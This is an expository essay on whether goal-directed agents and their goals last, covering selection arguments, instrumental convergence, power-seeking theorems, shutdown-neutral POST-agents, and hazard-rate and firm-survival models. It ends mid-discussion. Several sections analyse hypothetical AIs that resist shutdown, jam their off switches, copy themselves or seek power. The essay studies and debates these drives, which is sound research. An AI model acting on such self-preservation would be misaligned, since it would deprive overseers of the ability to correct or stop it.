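# Whether goal-directed agents and their values last: self-preservation, drift and selection over long time horizons

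## The argument that only survival-seeking agents last

A goal-directed agent is anything that chooses its actions by their likely effects. Examples include a person saving for a house, a chess program and, on some accounts, a firm. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how long such agents can last, and whether their goals can last as long as they do. Some writers think that an agent that doesn't put its own survival above everything else will eventually die, see its goal decay, or be replaced by agents that care only about surviving. Others reply that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay alive and to keep that goal, and that a digital agent, which can copy itself exactly, could keep its values fixed for a very long time. The answer matters to people who hope to build a powerful AI with a benevolent goal, because their plan works only if the AI keeps that goal.

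Anthony Berglas made the pessimistic case in a few paragraphs of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. Readers voted the post down heavily, but other writers have made much the same argument. His example is a stock one, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as it can.

He starts with an apple tree. In his view, making apples is the tree's way of keeping its genes in existence, not its purpose, because juicy fruit gets people to look after the tree. He sees a paperclip-making AI the same way. It makes paperclips because its owners would switch it off if it stopped. Without owners, making paperclips would use up resources that the AI could have used to stay in existence.

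If a random event or programming error strips the paperclip goal from one of several such AIs, Berglas argues, that AI falls back on the bare aim of existing. Without the overhead of another goal, it gets better at existing than the others and over time displaces them all. Giving an AI a goal is therefore like balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep it standing for a good while, but eventually a puff of wind tips it over, and it does not stand up again by itself.

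If an agent wanted to survive only in order to make paperclips, an error that deletes the paperclip goal also removes its reason to survive. The damaged copy would presumably do nothing until something else took its hardware. It could become a dedicated survivor only if it already wanted existence for its own sake. Berglas does believe this (he calls existence the one "super goal" of every agent), but then the story illustrates his conclusion without supporting it. The argument can avoid this problem because it needs only one dedicated survivor, and with enough copies and enough errors, one error may happen to produce an agent that wants only to last.

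In Berglas's analogy, the programming error is the wind that tips the pencil, and competition is the gravity that brings it down. Without rivals, an AI that lost its paperclip goal would not be pulled towards survival in particular. Berglas accepts that natural selection would not apply to a single AI with no competition. Such an AI is usually called a singleton, meaning a single agent or institution that no rival can displace. He doubts that this state would be stable, because any part of the AI that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. His analogy also has nothing to hold the pencil upright, whereas one reader of the post imagined a paperclip-maker that protects its goal by keeping its source code on several synchronised drives.

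### Wanting to survive, and surviving in order to do something else

Philosophers distinguish between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve a final goal. If a woman takes a night job to pay for her daughter's schooling, the schooling is her final goal, or close to it, and the job is instrumental. She would quit if a grandparent offered to pay the fees.

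Self-preservation, meaning acting to continue existing, can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that people seem to place some final value on their own survival, and that a designer could build an AI that places none on it. Such an AI might still protect itself because surviving would help it achieve its other goals, such as making paperclips.

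Jamie Freestone reverses this picture in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There is only one goal or drive*. Freestone thinks that if anything counts as a final goal, it is self-perpetuation, and that everything else living things do is instrumental to it. One of the post's examples is a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It lights up only when it detects a crowd of its own kind, a sign that it has reached the squid's light organ, where the squid feeds it sugar. On this view, it would be backwards to treat the bacterium's survival as a by-product of its glowing. Freestone expects AI to work the same way, because an agent can keep itself going without doing anything else, whereas any other activity requires it to keep going.

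That last observation is correct, and it makes survival a precondition of other goals, but not their purpose. Novelists have to breathe to write, for example, but they write for other reasons.

An observer usually could not tell an agent whose final goal is survival from one that seeks survival only to serve another goal, since both would guard their power supply. They would behave differently when survival conflicts with the other goal. A reader of Berglas's post gave the example of a paperclip-maker that has turned all the matter within reach into paperclips, except its own hardware. It would convert itself too if its final goal were paperclips, but would stop if its final goal were survival.

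### Ways for a goal to go missing

An agent can also survive but lose its goal. Value drift is any change in an agent's or a lineage's final goals that those goals did not call for. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. Goal preservation means acting to prevent such changes. A change that the old goals called for is not drift. For example, Bostrom describes an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a new final goal so that others will make deals with it.

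Erosion is value drift through the accumulation of small losses, without pressure towards any particular new goal. If a paperclip-making agent copies itself once a year and each copy loses a little of the definition of a paperclip, then after ten thousand years the latest copy may be making bent wire that can't hold paper, even though nobody wanted that result and no rival gained from it.

The goals most vulnerable to erosion are unconstrained values, those that neither selection nor any repair process holds in place. Suppose the same machine happens to prefer blue paperclips to red ones. If the colour doesn't affect how long the machine lasts, and the machine keeps no reference copy of the preference, nothing would restore it after an error deleted it.

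Selection is change in a population that happens because some inherited traits leave more copies, or last longer, than others. For example, an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria on a hospital ward, the few that resist it divide, and soon most of the bacteria there are resistant. Berglas's conclusion depends on selection, or something else that pushes in one direction, because erosion alone has no particular direction.

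### Which agents are possible, and which agents last

Berglas set out to refute the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argues that a sufficiently clever machine would not necessarily decide that counting sand is silly and take up something better, because skill at prediction and planning helps with any goal but gives no reason to choose one over another.

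This is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom writes of "logically possible" agents and adds in a note that it might still be hard to give a real system a chosen goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay, describes the usual arguments as meant to establish a very weak conclusion, that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation.

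The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how long they last. The title of Berglas's post therefore claims more than its argument could show. Even a proof that every paperclip-maker eventually loses to an agent dedicated to survival would not refute the thesis. Bostrom himself mentions a combination that might not last, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid.

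The argument could damage a stronger version of the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited, separates the weak claim that a paperclip-making agent is possible from the strong claim that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and faces no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips. According to the entry, the strong claim is in doubt if an agent with an unusual goal has special difficulty ensuring that it keeps pursuing that goal. By the same reasoning, the strong claim would be in doubt if paperclips were much harder to keep as a goal than survival.

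*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another LessWrong essay, concedes that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible in principle, but denies that goals like that remain a plausible outcome once real systems go through training, modify themselves and compete. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that Dan Hendrycks has likewise argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

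### Dying, changing and being outnumbered

"Agents that do not seek survival do not last" combines three claims: that such an agent dies sooner than a survival-seeker would, that its goal changes while it lives on, and that agents with its goal become a smaller share of a population. Each can be true while the others are false.

A kind of agent can last even if its members die early. The giant Pacific octopus dies soon after it breeds, yet the species survives. Suppose that paperclip machines wear themselves out in ten years, cautious machines last a hundred, and every machine builds one replacement of its own kind before it fails. Each paperclip machine passes on its goal intact, so paperclip machines keep their original share of the population.

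Agents can change goals even when none of them die and each goal keeps its share of the population. For example, a population might consist of a thousand machines that never wear out, half making paperclips and half making staples. If faulty updates turn five paperclip-makers into staple-makers and five staple-makers into paperclip-makers every year, both groups stay at five hundred. But each machine has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its current goal, and after a few centuries very few will have kept their original goal throughout.

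Agents of one kind can become a smaller share of the population simply because another kind multiplies faster. Imagine a population of ten paperclip-makers and ten machines that only copy themselves. The paperclip-makers double in number every year, while the copiers triple because they spend no effort on paperclips. After five years there are 320 paperclip-makers and 2,430 copiers. No machine has been destroyed or has changed its goal, but the paperclip-makers have gone from half of the population to about 12 percent.

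Freestone's post is mostly about agents that die early, such as an AI that wipes out humanity and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. Berglas describes one machine changing its goal and all the others then losing share. Evidence for one of these claims supports another only with a further premise. For example, a machine that reliably rewrites its own goals may or may not leave more copies than one that does not.

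The octopus also raises the question of what is supposed to survive. Berglas brings this up when discussing AIs that rewrite their own code. An AI that replaces itself with a better version has, from the old version's point of view, committed suicide, yet he expects AIs that do this to displace those that refuse. That seems right, but it is a problem for his argument, because such selection would favour lineages that last, whose members might care little about their own survival.

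### What turns the tautology into a prediction

The claim that what fails to persist disappears is true whatever happens, and both authors admit this. Berglas, replying to a critic, called it a tautology that the AIs with the goals best suited to existing will be the AIs that exist. Freestone writes "Sure, this is tautological", adding that it is hard to deny.

The bare formula is hard to deny because it says nothing about goals. A reader asked Berglas whether it is a rock's goal to exist, and many rocks have lasted longer than any animal. Berglas answered that a rock is passive, meaning that it produces no offspring resembling itself. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on copying and inheritance, which are not part of the bare formula.

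Biologists have had the same trouble with "the survival of the fittest". If the fittest are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the slogan is empty. Most philosophers of biology favour treating fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, even if it never breaks. Similarly, one organism is fitter than another in a certain environment if its traits make it more likely than not to leave more offspring there. The fitter organism may be unlucky, so the statement that it will leave more offspring can turn out false.

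Even this definition fails in some cases. An organism that has two offspring every year has the same average as one that alternates between one and three, but over any two years the steady line multiplies by four and the variable line by three. Complications like this have no obvious end, and the philosopher Robert Brandon left a blank term in his formula for fitness, which a biologist can fill in only after specifying the details of the case.

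Anyone making a prediction about agents has to supply the same details. They have to specify the goal and explain how it makes its holder less likely to survive or be copied, without relying on knowledge of which agents lasted. They also have to describe the rivals and the environment, and show that copies inherit the goal with some variation and that there is time for many rounds of copying. As one reader told Berglas, a newly built AI has not yet been through selection and might want almost anything.

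The size of the handicap matters as well. In a comment on Arbital's entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a simplified case in which luck spreads the productivity of two rival projects by a factor of about two. A 5 percent handicap then lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 percent to roughly 48. The handicap matters more in a longer contest if the luck averages out.

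Unless the argument specifies what kind of contest the agents are in, the same tautology can support nearly any prediction about which ones will win. Berglas expects the winners to be agents that want to exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts agents that pursue ever greater intelligence, while a commenter on that essay, with ants in mind, thinks that huge numbers of simple, fast-mutating agents might beat very smart ones. Each prediction assumes a different contest. The essay does list observations that would count against it, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, and agents with rigid, narrow targets that routinely beat agents built to optimise for intelligence. But a commenter who thought part of the essay sounded right had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

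## Why an agent that does not value survival may still protect itself

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an agent that puts no value on its own survival would usually protect itself anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it can't play chess while it is off, so by its own standards a shutdown is a very bad outcome. Omohundro expects the robot to resist being shut down unless its designers take special precautions.

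Bostrom applies the same reasoning to any agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. He expects it to hold for many goals but not all, and only "to some degree".

Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", and Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the agent has to struggle against. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. An AI could similarly protect itself only when doing so serves its other goals.

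### When protection is worth its price

Suppose an agent faces some danger and could pay to reduce it. Let *p* be the chance that the danger destroys the agent if it does nothing, and *q* the chance if it pays for protection. Let *V* be what the agent would achieve from now on if it survived, *W* what would happen towards the same goal without it, and *C* the cost of the protection, all measured in units of the goal. An agent that cares only about the goal should pay when

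(*p* − *q*) × (*V* − *W*) > *C*.

For example, a paperclip machine expects to make another 100,000 paperclips, and there is a 2 percent chance that a fire will destroy it before it starts. A fireproof casing would cut that chance to 1 percent but use up enough wire for 500 paperclips. The casing would save 1,000 paperclips on average (1 percent of 100,000), which is more than the 500 it uses up, so the machine builds it even though it doesn't care about its own survival.

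Now suppose the owners would replace the machine after a fire, and the replacement would make 60,000 of the 100,000 paperclips. A fire would then reduce output by only 40,000 paperclips. The casing would save 400 paperclips on average, but adding it would still mean making 500 fewer, so the machine goes without it.

Even without a successor, the machine would eventually stop adding protection. If a second casing also meant making 500 fewer paperclips and cut the danger from 1 percent to half a percent, it would save 500 on average, leaving no net gain. A machine whose only final goal was survival would add the second casing, and would keep adding protection as long as it reduced the danger at all. Other things being equal, Berglas's dedicated survivor would still outlast the paperclip machine, but by much less than if the paperclip machine took no precautions.

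Whether an agent protects itself also depends on what it would have to give up to do so. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, a critic of this family of arguments, distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, a casing would be useful to the machine with a successor, but the machine may not pursue one if doing so takes time or resources away from its goals.

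*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another philosophical critique, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The inequality assumes that an action promotes a goal if it raises the expected amount of whatever the agent wants. This account fits a goal like making paperclips better than it fits goals that don't come in amounts, such as keeping a promise.

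### Goals that give little reason to survive

An agent that has finished its work has nothing left to achieve, so *V* is zero. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has a reason to survive until it delivers the milk, but no reason to survive after that.

Bostrom warns that goals may not finish this neatly. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could never be certain that it had made them. It could count them again, then test the wire, then check the testing equipment, with each check adding a little less certainty than the one before. If it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it miscounted, surviving to check is worth at most a ten-thousandth of its goal, and almost any real sacrifice would outweigh that. But an agent whose only goal is almost certainly met may have no other use for its resources.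 It would then give up nothing it values by protecting itself, so even the tiny benefit is reason enough. A limited goal therefore removes the reason to survive only if the agent also cares about something that protection would use up.

Heavy discounting also shrinks *V*. Suppose the paperclip machine would make its 100,000 paperclips at a rate of 1,000 a year for a hundred years, and it values each year's output half as much as the previous year's. Its whole future is then worth about 2,000 paperclips (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). The casing now saves 20 paperclips but requires giving up 500. The machine would still give up 500 to escape a 50 percent chance of being destroyed tomorrow, since that would save 1,000.

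Discounting also matters less when the effort, like the benefit, lies in the future. Bostrom makes this point about an AI that sends out probes to gather resources. An agent deciding today gives almost no weight to the benefit of a probe launched in 100 million years, but it discounts the resources needed for the launch by the same factor. The case for protection is weakened by the delay between the effort and the benefit.

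Some agents are easy to replace, which raises *W*. Bostrom notes that software agents could make exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of one particular copy may matter little to any of them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicts that his chess robot will try to break into other machines and copy itself. If it succeeds, each copy has less reason to protect itself than the original had, because the others would go on playing chess without it.

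*W* can even exceed *V*. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal and says the weaker one might destroy itself to leave everything to the stronger. If the paperclip machine's successor would make 120,000 paperclips instead of 60,000, the casing would reduce average output by 200 paperclips even if it were free, because it would make the successor less likely to arrive.

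Some goals are best achieved if the agent dies. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to kill itself and that has the means to do so. Another example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends.

These exceptions cover most computer programs, which have short jobs and identical replacements. The pessimists worry about an AI that wants to look after people for centuries, and the exceptions don't apply to it. Nearly all of its work is still ahead, and it can't discount the future heavily if it cares about people who are not yet born. It would have a strong reason to protect itself, at least until it had reliable backups.

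### Workers that die for the colony

Replaceable parts are common in biology. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in its skin and her abdomen tears as she pulls away. Workers rarely breed, so a bee that stings leaves no offspring to inherit her readiness to sting, yet honeybees have kept stinging for millions of years.

The behaviour lasts because the queen also carries the relevant genes and passes them on to new queens and males. Suppose twenty workers die driving a bear away from a hive. In summer, the colony replaces them within a day and goes on to produce new colonies whose workers also sting. Timid workers would have survived, but the bear would have eaten the honey and the young, and the colony would have lost the hive. In terms of the inequality, a single worker's *W* is nearly as large as her *V*, because the colony does almost as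 well without her.

Unlike the octopus in the previous section, which breeds before it dies, a worker bee never breeds. Yet the colony lasts, so a pattern can persist through parts that leave no descendants. An AI made of many short-lived copies could last in the same way, with each copy giving itself up whenever that helped the rest. But the bees' pattern still depends on protection, because workers die defending the colony and the queen produces new ones. The AI would also need a way to replace lost copies, such as a protected master copy and a working process for making new ones.

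### Death in a mathematical agent

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what death means for an agent that chooses its actions to maximise its total expected reward. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Death means that the next observation never comes, so the agent can't act again.

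One way to represent an agent's risk of death is to let the probabilities of its possible next observations add up to less than 1. If the agent has a 70 percent chance of seeing a green light next and a 20 percent chance of seeing a red one, the missing 10 percent is its chance of dying. The agent receives nothing after death, so death is mathematically equivalent to a state that gives zero reward forever, even though nobody has to specify that value.

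Whether zero is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more cycles, with a reward of 0.4 in each. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each cycle of life gives a reward of −0.6 and living is worth −6. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and at least one action is worth more than zero, the agent avoids actions that bring certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

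This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which option an agent prefers. If all the options last equally long, their totals change by the same amount. Here the preference changes because the subtraction doesn't apply to death. If the designers made death an explicit state in the environment and subtracted 1 from its reward too, the agent would compare −0.6 a cycle with −1 a cycle and would again prefer to live.

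The result fits the inequality, because subtracting 1 changes *V* from 4 to −6 and leaves *W* at zero. An agent that would have given up some reward to protect itself would now do so to avoid being protected. A designer could switch an agent between these behaviors with a change to the scoring that looks minor. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might do this deliberately, as a kind of tripwire, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal AI would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself.

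AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It starts without knowing its environment, considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on what it observes. Martin and colleagues also prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is.

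Suppose an agent thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of death at each step. Its chance of surviving twenty steps is 100 percent if the environment is safe and about 12 percent if it is risky. If it survives all twenty, it lowers its estimate of the probability of danger from 50 percent to about 11 percent, even if the danger is real. Its own death was the only possible evidence of danger, and it couldn't have learned from that.

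The agent makes this mistake only about risks it takes. If walking off a cliff is fatal and AIXI always stays away from the edge, it gains no evidence that cliffs are harmless, and may go on believing that a fall would kill it. When it does take risks, it comes to underestimate *p* and does too little to protect itself, so it can die even if it always prefers life to death.

### Counting goals

Bostrom's claim concerns a wide range of goals, so proving it requires some way to count them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count reward functions, which assign a number to each state of a simplified world. These worlds have a finite number of states and fixed rules for how actions lead from one state to another. Turner and colleagues ask what an agent that plans perfectly would do under most reward functions.

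A reward function's values can be shuffled among the states to produce other reward functions. Here, an outcome is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the possible shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

A robot might be designed to maximize its average reward over an endless future, which it can spend in one of four states: switched off, or parked for good in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and being off gets the 4 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best to stay on and go somewhere else. This doesn't require a special aversion to being off, since staying in the kitchen forever is also best in only 6 cases. But the robot can leave the kitchen after a visit, whereas it can't come back from being off, so in those 18 cases it has to avoid the switch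 altogether.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost gets stuck on a "game over" screen, while one who dodges it can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The theorem shows that most reward functions make it best for the player not to die right now, but this is compatible with dying on purpose an hour later. In the paper's version of the game, the final screen shows where everything was when the player died, so different deaths lead to different final screens. The thousands of outcomes that a player keeps open by dodging the ghost therefore include later deaths.

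The tendency to keep options open also depends on how much an agent values later rewards. Turner and colleagues note that the number of later options makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its next reward. If the rewards of the states are independent and identically distributed, such an agent is as likely to choose a path that leads to few options as one that leads to many.

An agent sometimes does better by keeping fewer options open. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to all three possible destinations, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power, which they define as how well it could do on average across different goals. But when rewards are drawn at random, the direct road is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because that is how often the best destination is one of the two it reaches.

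"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges other limits. Its agents plan perfectly in finite worlds and can see everything relevant, whereas trained AI systems rarely find the best plan and usually see only part of their surroundings. The paper also states that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Gallow asks a similar question and gets a less clear-cut answer. He imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia and assumes that nobody knows anything about her desires. He assigns each complete way the world could turn out a random number representing how much she desires it, so that no outcome is more likely than another to please her. He then proves that in any single choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This includes a choice between living and dying, because worlds in which Sia has died are as likely to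 suit her desires as worlds in which she is alive.

The odds change when one choice leads to others. Suppose a game show offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She could plan to take any one of the five. Four of these five plans begin with waiting, so she will probably wait on the first day. Here Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that an agent with random goals tends to keep its options open.

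But keeping options open can mean risking death, as an example from Gallow shows. An agent called Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Nearly all of her possible plans involve playing at least once, because playing leads to more choices and the safe option leads to none. So if her desires are random and she can commit to a plan, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

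Gallow concludes that the convergence argument contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, at least as a prediction about an AI with unknown desires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite his work, say that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong such arguments are.

Gallow's objection is a good one against anyone who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals but still predicts that it will try to survive. It is much weaker against Omohundro's example, because the chess robot's goal isn't random. The robot wants to play chess, and it has to be running to do that. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and he calls it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. People mostly build machines for jobs that require the machines to be running. If an AI has a long job of that kind,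 the inequality gives it a reason to protect itself, without anyone having to count possible goals. Only experiments can show whether trained systems such as language models act on that reason.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a kind of agent that would work on a long task without resisting shutdown. He calls it a POST-agent, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does until it shuts down. A POST-agent that makes paperclips prefers a three-day run that produces 10 of them to a three-day run that produces 9. It has no preference between a three-day run and a five-day run, whatever each produces.

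Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. The agent has no preference between a three-day run with 10 paperclips and a five-day run with either 20 or 8. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would also be indifferent between 20 and 8 paperclips over the same five days, but it prefers 20. The agent is more like someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music, and still can't decide when the law firm adds a hundred pounds to the salary.

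Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, a POST-agent would ignore the probabilities of different run lengths when it makes decisions. Suppose a paperclip-maker has a 50 percent chance of shutting down after three days, with 10 paperclips made, and a 50 percent chance of shutting down after five days, with 20. It could use one paperclip's worth of wire to jam its off switch, which would raise the chance of a five-day run to 90 percent. An ordinary paperclip-maker would jam the switch, because that raises the expected number of paperclips from 15 to 18. A POST-agent considers each run length separately. Jamming the switch would leave it with one fewer paperclip in either case (9 instead of 10 after three days, or 19 instead of 20 after five), so it leaves the switch alone.

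The same reasoning would apply to threats unrelated to the off switch. If destruction by fire also counts as the end of a run, a POST-agent would not pay anything for the fireproof casing, because the casing would only make long runs more likely. It would also ignore a failing power supply, or a rival's plan to blow it up, if the only effect was to end the run sooner.

A paperclip-making machine that does not value survival would still guard against anything that reduces its output while it keeps running. It would lock up its wire if thieves were nearby, and take care on the stairs if a fall might leave it working with a broken arm. It might also resist a change to its goals, because if it stopped valuing paperclips it would make fewer of them, however long it ran.

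Whether a POST-agent protects itself therefore depends largely on what counts as the end of a run. If the designers counted only a press of the off switch, a machine that burned down on the second day would have had a long run in which it made almost nothing, so a POST-agent would have a reason to pay for the casing. But the designers would have to get the agent to learn exactly that distinction. If it learned to count anything that stopped the machine as the end of a run, it would leave its owners to deal with fires, power failures and saboteurs, and would last only as long as they did so.

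## The chance of lasting: hazard rates, ruin and the firm that maximises profit

An agent that protects itself only when the protection is worth the resources it takes will face some remaining danger. The paperclip machine in the previous section adds one fireproof casing and stops, so it still has a 1 percent risk of fire. Whether such risks are certain to destroy the agent in the end depends on how they change over time.

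The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next period, given survival so far. An agent has to get through every period in turn, so its chance of lasting *n* periods is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × ... × (1 − *h*ₙ),

where *h*₁ is the hazard in the first period, *h*₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. When the hazards are small, this is close to exp(−*H*), where *H* is their sum. If the hazards of an endless future add up to a finite number, the agent has some chance of lasting forever, provided that no single hazard is 100 percent. If the sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero.

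An agent that faces a constant hazard of 1 percent a century has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, but its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

Suppose the agent keeps getting safer, so that its hazard in century *k* is 1 percent divided by *k*². The hazard is 1 percent in the first century, a quarter of a percent in the second and one in a million in the hundredth. The hazards for all centuries add up to about 1.6 percent, so the agent has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever.

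If the hazard is 1 percent divided by *k* instead, the agent is certain to fail eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. But the hazards of the first 10,000 centuries add up to less than 10 percent, which leaves a 91 percent chance of lasting a million years. The chance doesn't fall to a half for about 7 × 10³¹ years. A proof that some kind of agent must eventually fail may therefore be irrelevant to any period people care about.

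An agent can lower its hazard rate by spreading out. An AI might run at five sites, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction per century, and rebuild any lost site before the next century starts. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same century is 1 in 10 billion, and the risk over a million years is about one in a million. But if there is also a 0.01 percent chance per century of something that destroys every site, such as a fault in the software they share, the chance of lasting a million years drops to about 37 percent, and adding a sixth site would make almost no difference.

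### Species and companies that don't get safer with age

Spreading out, learning and building up reserves should all make an agent safer as it gets older. Species and companies do some of these things too, but their survival records improve less with age than one might expect.

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published six and a half pages of survivorship curves for a wide range of living and extinct groups (*The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, a 2010 blog post). Each curve plots the logarithm of the number of species, genera or families still surviving against their age. If the hazard is constant, the same fraction dies out every million years and the curve is a straight line. Van Valen's curves were mostly close to straight, a result that became known as Van Valen's law. He restated it in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), claiming that it held for all or almost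 all ecologically similar groups with available data, although the extinction rate varied from group to group.

His explanation was the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. A species adapts, but so do its predators, prey and competitors, so it ends up no safer than before. If that is correct, an agent with rivals could improve for millions of years without lowering its hazard. A singleton's hazard could fall over time, because it has no rivals to keep up with.

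Later work has cast doubt on parts of the law. For one thing, it can hardly hold for both species and genera. Suppose each species has a 10 percent chance of dying out in any million years, independently of the others. A genus (a group of closely related species) has a hazard of 10 percent if it contains one species, but 0.1 percent if it contains three. The genera that survive longest have had the most time to branch into more species, so old genera tend to be safer than young ones even if a species' age makes no difference to its risk.

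The fossil record also includes five mass extinctions, which competition between neighbouring species does not easily explain. The average extinction rate of marine groups seems to have fallen over the past 540 million years, roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. If the rate kept falling that way forever, extinction would be certain but very slow, though half a billion years of data can't show whether it will.

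Company records look much like Van Valen's. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About half disappeared within ten years or so of first appearing in the database. A company that had been there for thirty years was roughly as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for ten. Fewer companies than expected disappeared in their first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares.

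In this study, a company disappeared when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45 percent of the disappearances, and bankruptcies and liquidations only 8 percent. An acquired company may carry on the same work under a new name, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a company's purposes last. Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from other exits and found a roughly constant hazard for both.

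The study also extended its result to much older companies. With a hazard of about 10 percent a year, 100 million companies would leave about 4,500 survivors after a century and none after two. But several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old, and Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006. Part of the mismatch comes from the choice of rate. One of the study's estimates, which accounts for companies still operating in 2009, is 5.8 percent a year, and at that rate about 900 companies would reach 200 years. Even so, neither rate makes a company as long-lived as Kongo Gumi at all likely.

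A few companies may have been much safer than the rest from the beginning. Suppose that 990 fragile companies face a hazard of 10 percent a year and 10 sturdy ones face 1 percent. After fifty years, about five fragile companies and six sturdy ones remain. The average hazard among the survivors has fallen from 10 percent to 5, although no company has become safer.

### Why a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail

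In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that natural selection works on firms. In his account, a firm that doesn't maximise profit loses resources and eventually closes, so economists can treat the survivors as profit maximisers, whatever their managers think they are doing. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled this argument mathematically and found that in the model, firms that maximise profit are the ones certain to fail.

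A profit maximiser values survival only because a bankrupt firm can't pay its owner. In the model, an entrepreneur starts with some capital, and the firm's earnings vary at random around a positive average. The entrepreneur can take money out at any time but can't put it back, and the firm fails as soon as its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected total the entrepreneur takes out before the firm fails, with later payments discounted at the market rate of interest.

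This definition counts money when the firm pays it out, not when the firm earns it. Dutta and Radner considered using earnings instead, but an entrepreneur who maximised expected earnings would never pay investors anything, because payments bring bankruptcy closer and don't affect what the firm earns while it survives. Dutta and Radner found this unacceptable in a definition of profit.

The entrepreneur has to decide how much to keep in the firm as a reserve. When the firm is nearly broke, a dollar left in is worth more than a dollar taken out, because it might save all the firm's future payments. As the reserve grows, the firm becomes less likely to need another dollar, but waiting for the money still has a cost. Dutta and Radner prove that there is a threshold, *b*\*, at which an extra dollar is worth the same inside the firm as outside it. A profit maximiser takes nothing out while the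 firm's capital is below *b*\* and immediately takes out anything above it.

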